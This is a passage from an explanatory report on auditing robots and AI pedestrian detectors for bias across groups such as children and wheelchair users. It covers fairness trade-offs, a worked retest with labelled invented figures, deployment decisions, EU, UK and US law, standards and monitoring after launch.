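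In Ng's example, a tourist asks a robot in a busy station for directions just before a distressed person reports a lost wallet. Staff have selected "urgent needs first", so the robot helps the second person and tells the tourist which rule it is following. The tourist can ask for an explanation or for a member of staff, and the robot logs the exchange for review.

This makes the rule visible, which is better than leaving it to a language model's default behavior. But Ng reports no trial, and the people waiting have no direct say in the list. Each rule also needs its own audit, because a robot that puts urgent needs first could still rate some groups' needs as less urgent. Ng acknowledges that some people will find it harder to challenge a decision. A deaf passenger may miss a spoken explanation, for example, so a low number of complaints from one group doesn't show that the robot treats that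 group well.

Software might also monitor AI systems for bias. In *FAIRTOPIA*, Vakali and Dimitriadis (2025) propose three "guardian" agents to oversee a system's data, training and deployment. The first would set limits, the second would recommend an outcome within them, and the third would revise the plan if the outcome missed the fairness goals. This is a position paper, and its procedure still needs work. As printed, it would loop forever if the system could never meet the fairness goals. The nearest evidence is the independent predictor that reduced planted bias in teams of language models, but that was a conventional statistical model with one narrow task. A guardian built on the same language model as the planner could easily share the planner's bias.

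### Equal scores at someone's expense

Many of these remedies can close a gap by making the better-served group worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down and argue that it is a normal result of how engineers pursue fairness. Engineers usually look for the most accurate model with a small enough gap. Reversing an answer that is 52% likely to be right loses 0.04 correct answers on average (0.52 − 0.48), while reversing one that is 80% likely to be right loses 0.6. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means reversing doubtful answers in both groups, in favour of the worse-served group and against the better-served one.

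Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. Both toolkits reached parity partly by lowering the better-off group's results. They also cite an analysis of computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced the average rate of correct detection for every group.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of adults and 85% of children, and engineers produce two new versions. Version A finds 86% of both groups. Version B finds 96% of adults and 92% of children. Version B is better for both groups, but version A would look better in a report that gave only the gap between adults and children.

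The objection from Mittelstadt and colleagues applies only to losses that benefit no one else, such as missing more adults when this does nothing for children. Sending a rescue drone to the suburbs falls outside it, because people there get the help that people in the centre lose.

Their remedy is a minimum detection rate for every group. If the minimum is 90%, version A fails and version B passes. But a minimum can lead to more missed pedestrians overall. Suppose the only choices were version C, which finds 97% of adults and 89% of children, and version D, which finds 93% and 91%. Only D meets the minimum. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, C misses 3.8 people in every 100 and D misses 7.2. A gain of two points among children doesn't justify nearly doubling the total misses, and the engineers should keep working until they have a version that meets the minimum without that increase.

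Two groups can also both meet a minimum rate with a large gap between them, such as 99% for one and 90% for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that gaps are a useful warning that something may be wrong. A retest can therefore keep both of the audit plan's limits, one on the gap and one on the worst-served group's miss rate, but it should also check that no group is worse off than before.

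### A worked retest

Suppose a maker of delivery robots has trained its detector with artificial wheelchair users and added a lidar check. An audit found that the old version served wheelchair users badly. Before running the new version, the tester sets four rules:

1. The miss rate in single images must be below 15% for every group, even at the top of its margin of error.
2. No group's miss rate may rise.
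3. The robot may make no more than three needless hard stops per 100 km.
4. The complete robot must give way in at least 95% of staged encounters with each group.

The tester gathers images of 600 new people from each group, none of whom appear in the training data or in the images engineers used to adjust the detector. This precaution is easy to neglect, and none of the fairness methods in the computer-vision analysis that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite had used separate data to measure error rates. The images include people at dusk, people seen from the side and people whose legs are hidden, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that posture and hidden joints affect detection. Both versions of the detector process the same images at the confidence threshold the robot uses on the street. The tester also stages 400 encounters per group with the complete robot. The results below are invented.

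| Test | Adults on foot | Children on foot | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in single images, old version | 8% | 17% | 24% |
| Missed in single images, new version | 7% | 12% | 10% |
| Robot gives way, old version | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Robot gives way, new version | 98% | 97% | 91% |

The detector meets the first two rules. Its highest miss rate is 12%, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, so even the top of that range is below 15%.

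The tester still checks which wheelchair users each version missed. The old version missed 144 of the 600, and the new one misses 60. The new version finds 96 people the old one missed, but it misses 12 the old one found. If most of those 12 push their chairs backward with their feet, the remedy has harmed a small group within the group it was meant to help, perhaps because none of the artificial pictures showed anyone moving that way. The engineers should add pictures of people who do and test again.

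The overall miss rate would have revealed little of this, because wheelchair users are too small a share of pedestrians to affect it much.

The robot fails the third rule, on overall safety, because needless hard stops have risen from two to five per 100 km. The lidar check is reacting to signposts, so the engineers change it to require a detection in two scans in a row. At ten scans a second, this delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 15 cm. Needless stops fall to 2.5 per 100 km. The change could affect how often the robot detects people or gives way to them, so the tester has to repeat those tests.

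The robot also fails the fourth rule, because it gives way to only 91% of wheelchair users. To find out why, the tester replaces the detector's output with a hand-checked list of everyone present. The rate rises only to 92%, so most of the remaining fault is in the stages after the detector. The engineers find that the prediction module treats wheelchairs as bicycles and predicts that they will speed past. After the engineers correct this and restore the detector's output, the robot gives way to 97% of wheelchair users, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, which satisfies the rule.

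By now the engineers have changed the robot several times in response to the same tests. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, five separate attempts give it a 23% chance of passing at least once. The tester should hold back a set of people and places from the start and use it only once, on the version the maker intends to release.

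## Deciding whether to deploy and monitoring afterwards

After a robot passes its retest, someone still has to decide where it may operate, what should make it stop, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable for people who did not agree to it.

### What the decision-maker needs

Suppose the delivery robot from the worked retest has now passed every test. The decision-maker should see the results for each group, with the number of people tested, the margin of error and the software version.

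The maker should also list the situations nobody tested. The retest covered adults on foot, children and wheelchair users, so it can't show how the robot behaves around a guide dog or a walking frame.

The next step is to set limits on where and how the robot may operate, which engineers call its operational design domain. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* suggests that if nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe for everything, it may be appropriate to validate the robot for particular domains instead. A delivery robot might be limited to daylight, walking speed and sidewalks at least two metres wide, with no waiting near curb cuts. These limits also need an audit, because if the narrow sidewalks are mostly in poorer districts, the width rule will mainly deny deliveries to people who live there.

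Finally, the decision-maker needs to know who can stop the robots and who takes over when that person is off duty. EU rules for autonomous mobile machines already provide for a supervisor. According to CEMA, a trade association for farm machinery makers, the machine must send the supervisor alerts, and the supervisor can stop it or bring it to a safe position. But a robot can't send an alert about somebody it hasn't detected. Someone also needs the authority to stop the whole fleet when a pattern of problems appears, without first asking the sales staff.

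| What the evidence shows | A sensible decision |
|---|---|
| The robot fails a safety test for one group | Keep it away from the public until engineers fix the cause and it passes again |
| It passes by day and fails at dusk | Allow daytime use only, with a cut-off the software enforces |
| Nobody has tested a group that uses the area | Test first, or choose another area |
| It passes, but with few participants | Run a small trial with an attendant beside each robot and a fixed end date |

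### When a failed test should bar deployment

The first row of the table follows a rule that Hundt and colleagues proposed along with their block experiments. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* explains that a system that fails a safety evaluation counts as unsafe to deploy until its developers have identified and mitigated the root causes. The rule adapts the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. The maker can't offset a failed evaluation with a good average elsewhere, because the hole is still there.

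Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the researchers also call for independent safety certification. One of them, Rumaisa Azeem, argues that AI directing a robot among vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

The rule needs some interpretation before anyone can use it. Testers should be allowed to check with fresh data whether a failure arose by chance, as long as the robot stays off the street in the meantime. For the "root cause" requirement, a workable standard is tracing the fault to a module, correcting it and passing a new test. If the rule required a complete explanation of a neural network, no learned system could ever return to service.

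The strongest objection is that delay harms people too. A driverless taxi might let a blind woman get to work on her own, and delay makes her wait longer for that. Delay may also lead to more deaths. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled introducing driverless cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers. In most of their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect cars.

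The choice can be painful even with good data. Suppose these are the pedestrians that a city's taxis injure in a year:

| Pedestrians injured | Human-driven taxis | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 5 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

A year's delay would spare five wheelchair users and injure 55 other people. Anyone who applies the rule here should admit that cost.

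But the objection is weaker than it looks in most real cases. RAND compared early deployment with waiting for nearly perfect vehicles, which could take decades, whereas repairing one known fault may take weeks. A restriction such as driving more slowly near crossings may also remove most of the extra danger to wheelchair users and keep most of the benefit of deploying. The benefit must be real, too. A taxi without a ramp can't carry someone who can't leave their wheelchair, but it can still hit them. A sidewalk delivery robot doesn't give the people it passes any mobility, so its maker can't easily justify a known risk to them by pointing to faster deliveries.

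### EU law

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that EU law doesn't define robots and has no comprehensive statute for them. The rules that apply depend on whether a robot counts as machinery, a car, a toy or a medical device.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with bias mainly in *Article 10*. The current official text, published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people "in relation to whom" the system is meant to be used. A pedestrian detector is meant to be used on pedestrians, so this wording should cover bystanders.

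For robots, the words "health and safety" matter more than the word "discrimination". EU equality directives cover race and sex in the supply of goods and services, but disability and age mainly at work. A detector that misses wheelchair users on the street might therefore not break EU discrimination law, though it affects their safety.

Article 10 doesn't require anyone to report results by group, but other parts of the Act require the technical file to state the system's accuracy for specific groups, and the instructions for use to do so "when appropriate". Regulators and buyers see these documents, but pedestrians have no general right to see them.

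Most robots and cars are outside these duties. The Act divides product laws into two lists, and AI in products on the second list is exempt from nearly all of its high-risk rules. Cars were always on the second list, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery there too. Under the same regulation, needing outside approval only because of risks such as radio interference no longer makes a product high-risk. This is relevant to delivery robots because almost all of them contain a radio.

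The remaining high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for guard robots that identify faces at a distance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. Designs on the market before the relevant date are exempt until they change significantly, and the maker can keep selling identical new units. This could discourage makers from redesigning a biased system, because a significant redesign would make all the duties apply.

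The European Commission must add requirements equivalent to those in the AI Act to the machinery rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions it must reflect covers data, documentation, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits the Act's article on contracts between suppliers and the power of equality bodies to obtain a maker's documents through the market regulator.

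Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, call the wait a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and which keeps no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They are right that workers depend on rules nobody has written yet. However, the original duties for such products would not have started until August 2027, so the change delays protection by a year but removes none that workers already had.

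Meanwhile, general machine safety law applies. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) aims to protect the health and safety of "persons, in particular consumers and professional users". This includes bystanders, though they aren't its main concern. The regulation excludes ordinary motor vehicles. Its main provisions replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (Murphy, 2026).

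The regulation requires an outside assessment of some learned safety components. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* describes these as components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety. A maker could argue that a detector no longer evolves if it stopped learning before sale. If regulators accept that, makers could assess many pedestrian detectors themselves. The new AI requirements might not apply to these detectors either, since they cover only components that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

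The new Article 4a, part of the July amendment, already lets developers and operators process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also can't pass it to anyone else, which complicates having an outside body hold the group labels. Article 4a is not among the few articles that apply to high-risk AI in machinery, so a robot maker may be safer relying on volunteers' explicit consent.

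### British and American law

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, and requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people. A taxi company, for example, can't let its cars drive past passengers in wheelchairs. But the service provisions protect people who want the service, so a pedestrian blocked by a robot making a delivery to someone else would struggle to use them. Their ban on age discrimination also excludes under-18s, so children, whom detectors miss most, can't use them to claim age discrimination.

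Public bodies have a wider duty to consider equality in everything they do. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live face recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court didn't accept that as an excuse. A council that allows robots on its pavements should expect to be asked whether it took reasonable steps to check their software for the same biases.

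The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which driverless cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in 2027. The principles protect everyone on the road, but if safety is judged by a single overall comparison, the taxis in the table above would pass despite doubling injuries for wheelchair users, because they halve injuries overall. The Act deals with disability more directly for passengers. Before granting a permit for a driverless passenger service, officials must consider how far the service will improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need, and permit holders must publish reports on what they have done for these passengers.

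American civil-rights law has a similar gap. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places such as restaurants and hotels, so it could apply to a robot waiter that served Black customers last. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers businesses and transport companies and prohibits methods that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. But federal rules under the ADA don't require a taxi company that buys ordinary cars to make any of them wheelchair-accessible.

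For bystanders, the most promising route under the ADA may be a claim against the city, because public bodies have to keep sidewalks accessible. In *Cohen v. City of Culver City* (2014), a disabled man fell while going around a vendor's display that blocked a curb ramp at an event held under a city permit. A federal appeals court allowed his ADA claim against the city to proceed. A robot parked on a curb ramp, as in Emily Ackerman's case, is hard to distinguish from that display if the city licensed the robot.

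Indirect discrimination by race is harder to pursue. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. The order can't repeal a statute, but it makes a federal investigation less likely.

US vehicle-safety law protects everyone on the road and doesn't require proof of discrimination. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. A car that regularly failed to stop for children would have such a defect, whatever the reason. The law covers vehicles built mainly for public roads, so sidewalk robots come under state and city rules, many of which require them to yield to pedestrians.

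### The Rite Aid case

The closest American precedent for punishing a company over a biased machine in a public place is a consumer law case. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020, hundreds of its stores had used face recognition to compare shoppers with a list of people suspected of theft or other trouble. Staff who got an alert might follow the shopper, search them or call the police. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

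According to the FTC, false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. The FTC also said in its complaint that the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, had put low-quality pictures on the list, had trained staff poorly, and hadn't tracked how often alerts were wrong. A company could make the same deployment mistakes with a security robot.

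The FTC didn't need an anti-discrimination statute. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The second condition fits robots well, because people can't avoid a machine they don't know is judging them. It is less certain whether someone who walks past a robot counts as a "consumer."

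The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. Rite Aid would have to test and monitor any later biometric system, including for errors that fall more heavily on people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and settled, so no court has ruled on the FTC's theory. Whether an agency chooses to bring such a case changes with its leadership.

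### What the standards require

Two recent standards deal with bias directly. Under IEEE 7003-2024, from the engineers' association IEEE, developers identify who could be affected, check whether the data represent them, assess the risks, and keep watching for changes after release. They record all this in a "bias profile". ISO/IEC TS 12791, also from 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias in systems that classify things or predict numbers, so it fits a person detector better than a planner that writes out its decisions in words.

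Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and neither limits how much performance may differ between groups. A company could follow the process, document that its detector misses far too many children, and still have a complete bias profile. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rates for each group as well as the certificate.

Robot safety standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, mostly address physical hazards. ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may press or strike each part of a worker's body, based partly on pain tests with 100 healthy adults. The limits may be too high for children and frail people, whom the tests did not include. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues warn that small groups of stakeholders write many robot standards and may overlook people unlike themselves.

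For vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, and UL 4600 covers the overall argument that a driverless vehicle is safe. A detector that misses wheelchair users without malfunctioning is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. But none of the three standards sets separate pass marks for demographic groups.

The closest thing to a test by group is an ordinary standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA adopted in 2024. It uses both adult and child dummies, so a car can't pass by stopping only for adults. But the child test takes place in daylight, although Li and colleagues found that detectors missed children most often at night, and no test uses a dummy in a wheelchair. Adding a nighttime child test and a wheelchair dummy would be a modest change to the existing standard.

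### Who answers for a part bought from someone else

A robot maker may buy a detector from one company and rent a language model from another. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about responsibility in such supply chains. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* summarises their finding that people at each stage call fairness important but out of scope. Model builders leave it to application builders, and vice versa.

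Each side has half a point. The detector's supplier doesn't know that the camera will sit at knee height, and the robot's maker doesn't know who was in the training pictures. A contract can deal with both problems:

- The supplier provides miss rates by group at the confidence threshold the robot will use, and lists known failures.
- The supplier gives notice before any update, and keeps the old version available until the maker has tested the new one.
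- The maker tests the complete robot and reports failures back to the supplier.
- The operator monitors the robots in use and can get the logs from both.

The AI Act requires something like this. Under the European Union's July amendment, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This duty has two large exceptions. It doesn't cover free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, and many robots could use a free detector. It also no longer covers machinery, because the supplier article isn't on the list that the Commission has to carry over. If somebody else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company normally has to disclose the system's known failure modes, unless it clearly stated beforehand that nobody should use the system that way.

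Other laws specify who is responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act requires each approved type of driverless car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how it drives. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Any injured person can claim, including a bystander, and both the robot's maker and the maker of a faulty component can be liable for the whole loss, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to work out which company's module failed. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not unequal treatment in itself, so it wouldn't have helped Ackerman, who got out of the road unhurt.

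Buying a system from a supplier doesn't excuse the company that uses it. According to the FTC, one of Rite Aid's suppliers stated in its contract that it gave no warranty of accuracy. The FTC treated this as a warning Rite Aid should have heeded.

### Monitoring by group

Once robots are in use, the absence of accidents is weaker evidence for small groups than for large ones. If there are no collisions in n encounters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose a fleet passes 300,000 people in a year, 3,000 of them wheelchair users, and hits nobody. The collision rate could still be

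wheelchair users: 3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

everyone else: 3 / 297,000 = 1 in 99,000

Near misses are more common than collisions, so they give an earlier warning. Suppose the robots have one near miss per 1,000 encounters with people on foot. At the same rate, 3,000 encounters a year with wheelchair users would produce about three near misses. The operator could decide in advance to pause the fleet if near misses with wheelchair users reach eight in a year. Chance alone would trigger a pause in about 1% of years. If the true rate were three times as high, a pause would follow in about 68% of years. Because the problem would go undetected in about one year in three, the operator has good reason to keep staging encounters after launch.

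Near-miss records also need a source independent of the robot's own detector. A robot that logs a near miss only when it detects somebody close by will leave out the people it never detected. Reviewers can find these missed cases by watching randomly chosen minutes of video and noting everyone they see, whether or not the robot reacted. The same review can measure how long people have to wait for the robot to move.

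Complaint counts also need to be divided by each group's number of encounters. If wheelchair users make 10 of 200 complaints but account for only 1% of encounters, they complain about five times as often per encounter as everyone else.

Most bystanders don't know who owns the robot and have no account with the company, so each robot should display a large, high-contrast ID number and a phone number that also accepts texts. Blind people can't see these numbers, so the robot should be able to say its ID number aloud, and the city's ordinary helpline should take complaints about any company's robots. The operator should save the robot's recording of the incident as soon as a complaint arrives, reply by a set date, and publish complaint totals by group. People who complain should be able to mention a disability without having to prove it.

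Developers should rerun the group tests before releasing any update to a detector, prediction module or planner. The law will not always require this. The European Union's machinery rules define a "substantial modification" as one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a scheduled software update may not count even if it changes whom the robot detects. When an operator rents a language model over the internet, the supplier can change the model overnight. Unless the contract fixes the version, the operator should rerun a short set of paired tests every day and stop using the model if the answers change.

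### What public incident data leave out

Outsiders can check a company's claims only if public records include the relevant details. NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. A report records whether the vehicle hit a pedestrian and how serious the injuries were, but has no field for the pedestrian's age, race or disability. The written account may mention a wheelchair, though companies can ask to keep that text confidential. The reports don't cover near misses, blocked curb cuts or sidewalk robots.

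The US database of fatal crashes is more detailed. It records a dead pedestrian's age and sex, usually includes race, and has codes for people using a wheelchair, cane or crutches. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in Road Crash Mortality Among Pedestrians Using Wheelchairs in the USA*, combined it with news reports, because each source missed some deaths, and estimated that pedestrians in wheelchairs were 36% more likely to be killed than pedestrians in general. Nobody can make a similar estimate for driverless cars from the public crash reports, and deaths are so rare that collecting enough of them for an estimate would take too long.

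Europe's machinery rules require governments to send the Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls", but only every five years. Governments don't have to record who was hurt. The AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, to include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights as well as deaths and serious injuries, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Once the reporting duty applies to machines in 2028, some cases of discrimination could be reported even if nobody was hurt.

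Regulators could fill much of the gap by adding two boxes to crash forms, one for approximate age and one for any visible mobility aid. Police officers and remote operators can usually complete both from what they see. Recording race would require asking the injured person a voluntary question afterwards. To protect privacy, the published figures should combine reports from several months.
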